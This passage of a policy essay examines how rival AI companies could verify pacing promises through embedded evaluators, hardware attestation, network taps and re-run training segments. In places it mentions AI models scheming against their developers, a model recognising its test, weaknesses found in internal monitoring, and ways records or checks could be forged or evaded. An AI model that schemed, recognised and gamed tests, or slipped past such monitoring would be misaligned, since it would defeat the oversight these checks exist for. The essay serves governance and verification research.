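Counting FLOP instead would stop that trick, but a company could still do something simpler and run large, uninteresting experiments to use up the quota. More compute also doesn't always help safety researchers. If a team needs five more good people, giving it a thousand more chips raises the recorded spending on safety without helping the team. Some waste may be acceptable, since a company that has to spend the money anyway has at least some reason to spend it well.

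### Promises to leave an idea alone

Research plans are the hardest to check. Weights are a file and a budget leaves records, but if the parties promise to stay out of fully automated AI research, a violation may consist of a few people thinking about a problem and trying things out. RAND describes the ideas that improve AI systems as spread across code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's expertise. Its concern is theft, and it identifies 44 methods in nine categories. An inspector looking for forbidden research would have the same difficulty as a security team protecting research, because the ideas are not all in one place.

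The experiments can use very little compute. At the rate calculated earlier for Colossus 2, a thousandth of the site could do 10^22 FLOP in about three hours, enough to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 240 billion tokens. Nobody watching the building would notice, and even someone with a list of the jobs run there would see only one small training run among hundreds.

Interviews are of limited help. If five of a company's 1,000 researchers are working on a forbidden project and an inspector interviews 50 people at random, the chance of meeting at least one of the five is about 23 per cent. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take around 450 interviews, and at least one of the five researchers interviewed would still have to tell the truth.

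A confession might not settle much either, because safety and capability research overlap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training, owes much to researchers who wanted AI systems to do what people intend. It then helped turn language models into products like ChatGPT. The Superalignment team's work is even harder to classify, because the team planned to build an automated researcher, roughly as able as a human, and set it to work on alignment. A ban on automated AI research would have stopped the project that OpenAI's 20 per cent was for. But an exemption for safety would have let OpenAI build more or less what the ban was meant to prevent, since a system that can do alignment research can probably do most other AI research too.

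So the promise is grade 4. An evaluator with access could sometimes prove a breach, for instance by finding a project plan, but could almost never prove that no breach had occurred.

Avoiding automated research would also require companies to give up something central to their business. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that its core plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Such a filing gives outsiders some useful evidence of a company's broad intentions, because misleading investors is illegal. If a company promised its rivals to avoid automated research while telling investors that its future depended on it, anyone could notice the contradiction. But a filing won't describe individual projects, and a privately held company may not have to file one.

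Competition law is a further obstacle. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the arrangement. AI companies would have a better motive for holding back a technology, but they would want legal clearance first.

### Declaring research instead

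Instead of the ban, the parties could require each company to declare any research programme above an agreed size before starting it, and to publish the main methods and results within, say, six months. Rivals could see whether a declaration had appeared on time. Its completeness would be grade 3 for large programmes, which leave budgets and job records, and grade 4 for a handful of people working below the limit.

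A company that wanted to hide a project would split it into pieces under the limit or describe it in dull, general terms. "Tools to improve engineering productivity" could cover much automated AI research. A company could also report its plans honestly and still do the work its rivals fear, because announcing a programme doesn't slow it down. To stop the results from taking effect, the parties would have to rely on other limits, such as a waiting period before a new model can work on its successor.

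Publishing the methods that companies declare can even make matters worse, because developers that never joined the agreement can use them too. RAND warns that disclosing such ideas can lower the barriers to dangerous capabilities. The parties could give the details to a government or a shared reviewer and publish only a title and a date. They could also wait a year before publishing, which would protect the leader's advantage better, but by then both the method and the evidence of a breach might be out of date.

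## Outside evaluators working inside a rival

An embedded evaluator can see the dates, budgets and job records relevant to most promises, but this helps a rival only if the findings reach the rival without exposing trade secrets and without the company secretly editing them.

### From access to a verdict

Suppose a company has promised its rivals that it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in capability research. An evaluator could check this in five steps.

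| Step | In this example | What a rival receives | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The company opens its training logs and job records | The terms, if someone publishes them | The records are complete |
| Claim | "No capability research used the model before 15 March" | The wording | The wording leaves no loophole |
| Evidence | The evaluator reads the records and questions staff | A summary at most | The evaluator looked in the right places |
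| Judgement | Kept, broken or impossible to tell | The verdict | The evaluator is competent and honest |
| Publication | The evaluator reports to all the parties | Whatever the company did not remove | The company removed nothing that mattered |

The evaluator must be able to report that it is impossible to tell whether the company complied. Otherwise, an evaluator who was refused a crucial log would have to either accuse the company without proof or clear it.

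A breach can slip through at any of these steps, so the chances multiply. Suppose that a company breaks its promise and that the records open to the evaluator contain signs of it 80 per cent of the time. The evaluator notices the signs in 70 per cent of those cases, judges them to be a breach in 90 per cent of the cases it notices, and is free to tell the rivals half the time:

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.25

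The first example of a self-enforcing promise required at least a one-third chance of detection, so this promise would fail. If the company could not withhold the verdict, the chance would rise to about 50 per cent and the promise would hold. The figures are invented, but publication terms can matter as much as the evaluator's skill.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, says the company has started giving employee-like access to a team from METR. It also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and says Anthropic is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*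 (2026) reports that Anthropic can require the METR employees to redact some sensitive findings but cannot veto the publication of their conclusions.

Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the material would help malicious actors and some, such as information about compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are meant to see this material and publish reasoned conclusions. A rival would need the compute and training information to check most limits on pace, so under this arrangement it would have to take the evaluator's word.

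Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why tests of a finished model are not enough. The problem behind the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors a model everywhere it uses it, and testing the model alone cannot check those procedures.

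### How access changed METR's conclusions

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports before it had anyone embedded there. For its review of a pilot report in 2025, METR received non-public evidence: existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. A reviewer relying on evidence like this mostly learns about things it thought to ask for.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that the survey provided little evidence anyway. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A rival who heard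 only that METR agreed would not know that Anthropic's own case had failed to convince METR.

On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August report, without employee-like access. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

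The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A competitor with only the public version would have overestimated the monitoring, even after reading carefully. A fuller copy of just one document changed the reviewers' minds, so continuing access might reveal much more.

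METR had much wider access for two documents it published on 5 November. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

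The October review was published without redactions, although Anthropic had the right to make them and even to veto publication. This may be partly because its subject was less commercially sensitive than the November assessment's. But an evaluator who sees more secrets will generally have to leave more out, and Anthropic's redactions were meant to keep information from other developers, the readers an agreement would need to convince. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together. A competitor therefore had to trust METR on a question that was difficult even for people who had seen the unredacted evidence.

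The review also appeared 113 days after the date of the models it covered. That delay might be acceptable for checking a limit on training runs, but a verdict on a 14-day wait would arrive more than three months after the wait ended. An agreement would need short, frequent verdicts, with long reports following later.

### OpenAI's pilots

Sam Altman called Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors.

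| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
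| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; some findings published |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge of employee-like access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that the company is retreating from the pledge. He thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work.

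The assessors' own descriptions support him on access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff can ask for more during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether they get it. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

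How much this matters to a rival depends on the promise being checked. An evaluator who wants to know whether a declared training run stayed under a limit needs the run's logs and has little use for Slack. But the first sign of an undeclared run might be a casual message or a remark at lunch, which an evaluator with a fixed list of documents and contacts would probably miss.

The publication terms are a bigger obstacle for an agreement on pace. Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it discovered that OpenAI had broken a 14-day wait, it could not tell anyone outside the company as long as the model stayed unreleased. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but rivals have no seat on it.

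Under a different restriction, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential. A rival could then question OpenAI about what it refused to confirm, though a refusal wouldn't prove a breach.

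Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. In October, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, including Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and were weakening accountability to third parties. They have an obvious grievance, but an engineer deciding whether to mention a suspicious job to an assessor would probably remember the firings, whatever the reasons for them.

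The other signatories of the Accord have expressed support for outside evaluators but given few details. An open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), links to posts by Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as examples of company leaders calling for outside evaluators. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes a report that Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic worked on with METR earlier in 2026, so four rivals have already accepted the same evaluator for one piece of work. The external auditors due under the Accord need not have employee-like access.

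### Testing claims one at a time

An evaluator with a badge and no particular question could spend months reading documents without producing anything a rival could use. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a more definite task, in which the developer makes specific safety claims and the evaluator tries to verify or falsify them. The proposal concerns scheming, meaning AI models that covertly subvert their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make:

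1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitoring would detect reasoning that led to it.

Claims like these are easier to disprove than to prove. One logged attempt disproves the third claim. But if an evaluator reads 3,000 randomly chosen sessions and finds no attempt, they can only conclude from the rule of three that the rate is below about 0.1 per cent. A million sessions could still include up to about 1,000 attempts.

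Many promises between companies would be easier to check this way than Apollo's claims, because they concern quantities and dates. For example, an evaluator could check the claim "This model took less than 10^26 FLOP, including any teacher model" against the training records. Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* describes training-run assessments, in which a third party examines intermediate checkpoints, practice attempts, reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs. These assessments are meant to detect scheming, but evaluators could also use them to establish when training ended and how much compute it used.

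An agreement would have to change who writes the claims, because a developer that writes its own can choose ones it is sure to pass. The parties should write the claims together, before anyone knows which company will find them inconvenient.

Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions. In an agreement between rivals, a finding could matter even if the evaluated company's management ignored it, because the other parties could respond.

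### Is the evaluator independent?

Gyges (2026) makes the most hostile case against the arrangement, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for financial auditors.

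Gyges also objects to METR's funding. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which can be worth a lot. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects that the funders expected the RAND money to reach METR, but admits having no proof. This grant is only part of METR's funding. In August, METR reported raising commitments of around $71 million in six months.

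These ties don't show that METR has softened a finding, and some of its reviews of Anthropic have been quite unflattering. But a rival has to decide whether to rely on METR's next verdict, which could harm Anthropic much more than a critical review. Declaring a breach that would release five competitors from a limit would strain the friendships more than criticising a survey does.

Accenture is less likely to have the social ties but has stronger commercial ones. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture while saying pooled or government funding would be better. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter, which has more than 100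 signatories, says evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture might not meet that standard, because it makes money by helping clients deploy AI, probably including Anthropic's.

An agreement between rivals could solve much of the funding problem. If six companies paid equal shares into a common fund, and the fund chose the evaluators, each company would provide only a sixth of the money for its own inspection. The other five would want a strict inspector, perhaps even one that was too strict, so the inspected company would need some way to appeal.

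Social ties are harder to remove, because few people know enough to do the work and many of them know each other. Apollo Research excludes staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, and an agreement could extend this rule to close personal relationships. Gyges suggests that METR have an accounting firm publicly review its conflicts of interest, which would be cheap. In its letter, the Forum also asks companies to embed several organisations and let them say where they disagree. That would help most if the evaluators came from different social circles.

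### Small teams and revocable access

METR has about 35 employees, by Gyges's account, and Anthropic has thousands. Six people can't watch all of a company that size, but they may not need to. Suppose they each read 20 job records a day for 60 working days. Together they would read 7,200 records, chosen at random from a million. If 1,000 of the million broke a rule, the team would almost certainly find at least one. If only ten did, the chance of finding any would be about 7 per cent. A small team can therefore detect a widespread breach but will probably miss one confined to a few jobs, unless it gets a tip or has software that can search all the records.

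Short visits can also be productive. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A later three-week exercise at OpenAI, with someone from Redwood Research, also found several.

Gyges's remaining objection is that Anthropic can remove the evaluators at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor. This is true, but rivals would see an expulsion. The agreement could treat expulsion itself as a breach, so that a company would gain nothing by removing an evaluator who was about to report a breach. A harder case is a company that keeps the evaluators but slowly narrows what they can see. Transluce's terms partly address this, because it will publish which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined. A law would be stronger, since a company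 can't opt out of it.

| Objection | What an agreement could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Social ties | Recusal, outside review of conflicts, several evaluators | A small field in which people know each other |
| Payment by the inspected company | A common fund that chooses the evaluators | Pressure from rivals for harsh verdicts |
| Small teams | Random samples, search tools, more staff | Breaches confined to a few jobs |
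| Revocable access | Count an expulsion as a breach; publish refused requests | Restrictions too minor to look like a refusal |
| Company control over publication | Allow redaction of evidence but never of the verdict | Rivals can't check the reasoning |
| Immature science | Agree on tests and scoring in advance | Tests may still miss what matters |

Better contract terms would help least with the last problem. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the state of the science as well as evaluators' independence. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, similarly says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

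### A screen between competitors

If an evaluator reports "kept" on a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a rival learns only that the run was below the limit. Limiting the report in this way protects commercial secrets and reduces antitrust risk. American law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts can treat an exchange of sensitive information between competitors as evidence of such an agreement or, in some cases, as a violation in itself. If OpenAI and Anthropic told each other how much compute they would use next quarter, each could reduce its own spending accordingly, whereas a verdict on a past limit would reveal much less about their plans.

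An exchange of information between competitors can be illegal even if it goes through a third party. Until 2023, American guidance for health care treated surveys of prices and wages as generally safe if a third party ran them, the data were more than three months old, and the results combined data from enough companies that nobody could identify any one of them. The Justice Department withdrew the guidance that year. It also sued Agri Stats, which collected data from competing meat processors and sent them detailed reports, accusing it of helping them restrict competition. An evaluator that passed detailed figures between AI companies could face a similar accusation.

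The questions therefore need to be few and fixed in advance. If a rival could keep asking whether a run was above different figures, ten yes-or-no answers could narrow the run's size to about a thousandth of the original range. The evaluator should say only whether the company kept the agreed limit, and not by how much unless the parties need that to decide on a response.

Using an outside evaluator as a screen addresses only the exchange of information between rivals. If the limit itself illegally restrains competition, even a careful evaluator won't make it legal, and a record of each company's compliance might help the prosecution. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. For promises such as protecting the weights or testing before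 internal use, they may be right that companies can do a lot without an exemption, but a joint limit on growth would be legally riskier.

An outside evaluator can also leak a company's secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public AI models and later probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. But an organisation with access to several frontier developers is an attractive target, and its staff could accidentally carry a good idea from one company to another. Apollo limits sensitive information to as few people as practical. An evaluator that serves several rivals could go further by giving each company a separate team and letting the teams share verdicts but not evidence.

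### Which promises become checkable

With an evaluator who has the right access and can publish the verdict, most grade 3 provisions become usable between rivals.

| Provision | With an embedded evaluator | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity cap that includes rented chips | Checkable from contracts and bills | Capacity rented through another firm |
| Training-run limit | Checkable from training records, including secret teacher models | Runs missing from the records |
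| 14-day wait, or a pretraining delay with a fixed date | Checkable from dated job records | Capability research labelled as security work |
| Capability threshold set as a score | Checkable by repeating the test | A model that recognises the test |
| Capability threshold set as a phrase | Still close to grade 4 | The evaluator's opinion replaces the company's |
| Account reviews and limits on internal access | Checkable from samples of records | Changes between visits |
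| Weight security at a stated level | Checkable by a specialist assessor | Attacks outside the standard |
| Share of compute for safety | Checkable with an agreed list of activities | Wasteful work that counts towards the share |
| No automated AI research | Still grade 4 | A few people working quietly |

None of the arrangements at Anthropic or OpenAI is yet set up to give rivals these verdicts. OpenAI's assessors are looking at alignment and safeguards. METR's work at Anthropic comes closer to checking pace, but METR estimated the speed of research and did not have to certify that Anthropic had stayed within a limit. A useful first trial might be to check a fixed start date for pretraining, because the evaluator could give the verdict in one word and Anthropic would have almost nothing to redact.

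For most of these provisions, evaluators still depend on records from the company's own staff and software. The company could leave a forbidden job out of the log, and the evaluators might never learn that it had run unless the chips kept a record that the company could not alter.

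## Technical checks on what a data centre computes

Chips and network equipment can keep records without revealing the model, because the checker can work with hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files. Any change to a file changes its hash, but nobody can work out the contents of a large file from its hash. So a company can hand over the hash of a training file now and open the file later on a sealed computer, and the checker will know that it is the same file.

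### Shavit's scheme for training runs

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a scheme of this kind for governments, but companies could use the same steps:

1. At random moments, each chip's firmware (its built-in software) saves a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory and records the hash.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the settings, the data in order and regular checkpoints, and gives the checker the hashes.
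3. The checker inspects a random sample of chips and asks which training run each snapshot came from.
4. The developer loads the transcript into a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The checker re-runs random segments of the training, from one checkpoint to the next, and compares the results.
5. Software in the cluster works out whether the run broke a rule and reports only the answer.

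The snapshots must be taken at random times because a company that knew when the next one was due could load a harmless model beforehand.

The checker needs to inspect only a small share of the chips. Suppose the limit is 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, and a company with 100,000 H100s trains a model with twice that. Only snapshots from the second half of the run show a violation, since the company could legally have stopped halfway. If the second half takes a year, it occupies about 4,000 of the 100,000 chips at full speed. A chip that saves a snapshot every ten days on average has a 95 per cent chance of saving at least one in a month. Each inspection of a randomly chosen chip therefore has a chance of just under 4 per cent of finding evidence, and 60 inspections over the year give a 90 per cent chance. For a limit of about 10^25 FLOP, the checker would need about 770 inspections to have the same chance.

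### How many segments to re-run

If 1 per cent of the segments in a company's records are false and the checker re-runs 300 segments at random, the chance of catching at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. This chance hardly depends on the total number of segments, so checking a huge run need not take much more work than checking a small one. If a run of 10^26 FLOP has 100,000 equal segments, re-running 300 of them takes 0.3 per cent of the original compute. A trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s could do this in about nine days.

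But at the rate worked out earlier for Colossus 2, 1 per cent of a year's computation is 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for nearly three runs of 10^26 FLOP. To rule out hidden work on that scale, the checker would have to detect false records even if they made up only 0.1 per cent of the total. According to Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, this takes about 3,000 checks for the same confidence.

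The formula also assumes that a check always detects a false segment. If checks detect only half of the false segments they examine, and 1 per cent of all segments are false, the chance that 300 checks detect at least one falls from 95 to 78 per cent.

A segment can fail the check even if the company reported it honestly. Chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, so repeating a training step seldom gives identical weights. *OVIG* (2026) and *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) therefore both accept small differences. The tolerance has to be wide, because even if only one honestly reported segment in 1,000 failed, 26 per cent of honest companies would fail at least one of 300 checks. The checker should probably repeat a failed segment on other hardware before telling any rivals about it.

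A determined company might instead invent a transcript that passes the checks. Shavit left finding a provably reliable test as an open problem, and researchers had already found ways to fool earlier versions. Forgery would be harder if the developer handed over hashes of its data and settings before training, when it could not yet know which snapshots the chips would take. This works badly for reinforcement learning, because much of the data is generated during training.

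The most important assumption is that the checker knows about every relevant chip, because even a perfect transcript of the declared runs cannot reveal a run on chips that the company never mentioned. The firmware must also be genuine, and many older chips lack the security features to prove that it is. Shavit had no reliable way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt.

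### Six layers of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into four questions: whether the declared jobs happened as described, whether they followed the rules, whether the known data centres ran anything else, and whether there are undeclared data centres. It proposes six largely independent layers of evidence, each of which could in principle help answer all four.

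| Layer | What it could detect | How intrusive it is | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Which code and model a chip ran | Very, unless the chip keeps the details confidential | Basic versions exist; robust ones may need new chips |
| Network taps | Traffic between chips that doesn't fit the declared job | Very, because the taps handle secret data | Engineers can add some to existing sites; the strongest need redesigned hardware |
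| Power meters and other sensors, with re-running of samples | Chip use that the declared jobs don't explain | Slightly for meters, more for re-running | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any breach that staff know about | Moderately, if staff may report only breaches | Usable now |
| Staff interviews | Accounts that contradict each other | Moderately, if the questions are narrow | Usable now |
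| National intelligence | Any breach, including hidden sites | Very, and without consent | Usable now, but only by governments |

Companies would have to do without the last layer. Their problem is otherwise easier than the one Baker and colleagues consider, in which a government conspires with its chip makers and cloud companies to deceive a foreign inspector. The security features in today's chips would probably not withstand such a conspiracy. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who broke an Intel security chip with a laptop in 2020, and replacing four million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion. An AI company trying to cheat its rivals, by contrast, would usually have to fool Nvidia as well, and would risk a lawsuit from anyone who found out.

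A company that breached the agreement would also need its staff to keep quiet. The published contributor lists for GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini had 287, 529 and 1,254 names. Not all of these people would know about a breach, but one person reporting it might be enough. This protection will weaken as AI agents take over more of the work, because fewer people will be there to notice a breach.

### What is usable now

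In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimated how long various verification methods would take to develop. The estimates date from November 2024 and were made with governments in mind, so they are only a rough guide for companies.

| Method | What it detects | How intrusive it is | Estimate in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, owners and locations | Chips that appear in sales records but not in the register | Reveals capacity | Under 1 year |
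| Inspectors who check serial numbers | Missing or substituted chips | Requires entry to the building | Under 1 year |
| Cameras pointed at the chips | Removal or tampering | Continuous, but shows no code | Under 1 year |
| Limits on network speed between groups of chips | Prevents large training runs rather than detecting them | Requires access to cables, but not code | Small changes to existing technology |
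| Location checks by timed signals | Chips in the wrong region | Reveals a rough location | 2–4 years |
| Re-running samples of jobs | False job records | Requires a trusted cluster | Years of research |

Location checks have since made some progress. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia plans to apply them to specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States, but has given no start date. The checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, so they could show that a chip had left the country but not that it had moved to a nearby building.

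Network limits are the most useful of the simple methods, because text takes up very little space compared with the data that chips exchange in training. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, say, 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and slow ones to everything else. Suppose such a group produces 100,000 tokens a second. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) estimate that the formatting around each token takes up about 200 bytes, so the group needs to send roughly 20 megabytes a second. If it were helping to train a model with 400 billion parameters, it might have to send 800 gigabytes after each step, at two bytes per parameter. At 20 megabytes a second, that would take about 11 hours, and a training run has many thousands of steps. Developers are finding ways to exchange less data, so the parties would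 have to review the limit regularly.

Power meters are less conclusive. During training, chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, which makes a data centre's power draw dip by about 30 per cent roughly once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) proposes looking for this pattern, but tests the method only on synthetic data. The detector would also pick up permitted training and could not reliably show how big a run was, and a company could try to smooth out the dips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses real measurements, but only from one Nvidia H200. For now, an unexpected power pattern justifies questioning a company but not accusing it.

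### Three claims a company might make

Network limits could show fairly convincingly that a cluster had not taken part in a large training run, but that would not be enough to verify that it only serves customers. A model that writes practice attempts for reinforcement learning, or does research for the company's own engineers, uses the chips in much the same way as one that answers customers, so the checker would also need to know who received the output. The companies could instead promise not to do large training runs on the cluster, which is easier to check but leaves out much of what rivals worry about.

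To check that a training run stayed under the compute limit, the checker would re-run samples of the transcript and add up the compute. The transcript includes the training data, so the checker could also ask which model had produced any synthetic data and count the compute used to produce it. The company could still have carried out a second, undeclared run. Scher and Thiergart's answer is "compute accounting", in which the company shows that its other jobs left too few chip-hours for a forbidden run. Even an honest company would struggle to show this if it left many chips idle or described thousands of small experiments vaguely.

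The claim "this internal model is the one that passed its tests" is the closest to being checkable with current hardware. The tester records a hash of the model's weights, and the chips that later run the model confirm that its hash matches. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* explains that chips can do this through confidential computing, which seals off part of a chip and can prove to an outsider what code is running there. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, this already works on a limited scale for less sensitive computations on Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell chips, but a scalable system for the most sensitive ones may take a few years of intense effort. The record should also include the model's tools and instructions, because the same weights can do more with better tools. Even then, a matching hash doesn't show whether the tests were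 adequate.

### Checking a waiting period

Checking a wait before internal use, such as Anthropic's 14 days, needs a variant of the last claim. On the day training ends, the company would give the checker the new model's hash. Until the wait was over, the company's research computers could run only models on an approved list. Cankaya proposes such a list for models that a company uses only internally. A list of *banned* models would be much easier to get around, since a tiny change to the new model's weights would change its hash.

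To check the list, Cankaya and colleagues would put a device on every cable that connects a cluster to anything outside it, including the rest of the company. The device hashes everything that passes. The checker later picks some hashes at random, and the company has to produce the original data in a sealed environment, where the checker can re-run the request and see whether an approved model gives the same answer. If 1 per cent of the answers engineers received came from the new model, 300 checks would probably reveal it, but if the engineers asked it only a few very important questions, the checks would probably miss them.

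Agents that work entirely inside the cluster are harder to check, because nothing crosses the cable until they send out their results. The exemption for safety work is also still hard to check, because hardware can show that a model ran but not why. The company could confine the new model to a separate, fairly small cluster during the wait, and an evaluator could read a sample of the output. Network limits and chip inventories would add little, because a company can use a model for research without new chips or a large training run.

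### Prototypes and money in 2026

The July letter asked the American government to support tools for pacing AI. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the small group of engineers working on them. One of their companies, Amodo, is using a rack of H200s to build a pilot system that combines network taps with re-running samples. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo asks governments and AI developers which claims they most want to check, since some tools suit only one claim.

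Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project with 16 H100s at a government-funded research institute. The verification equipment is meant to show where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model they have loaded. The institute will oversee a team that tries to defeat these checks. Lucid will not see the test plan in advance, and the results will become public even if the checks fail. One target is to estimate computation from power use to within 10 per cent.

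That is a good way to find out what works, but it is far from a frontier data centre. Lucid acknowledges that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips. It also cites an Amodo review that rates several necessary parts as "not on track", including the security of the re-running servers and the proper installation of taps. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. David is not an expert, but Lucid assesses the technology's readiness in much the same way, despite having every reason to be optimistic about its own product.

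The known funding is far smaller than what Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend on human evaluation. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one family of devices, with another $2–10 million expected from a 2025 announcement. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration of their device in a few months, so even one large AI company could pay for a lot of progress at this stage.

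### Who would run the checks

Companies would have to hire an inspectorate, whereas states could create one by treaty. Baker and colleagues point out that an inspected party can more easily trust a third party than a rival not to steal secrets or sabotage equipment, though the third party takes longer to set up. The evaluators already working inside AI companies could do some of the inspections, but most would need to hire people who understand chips and networks.

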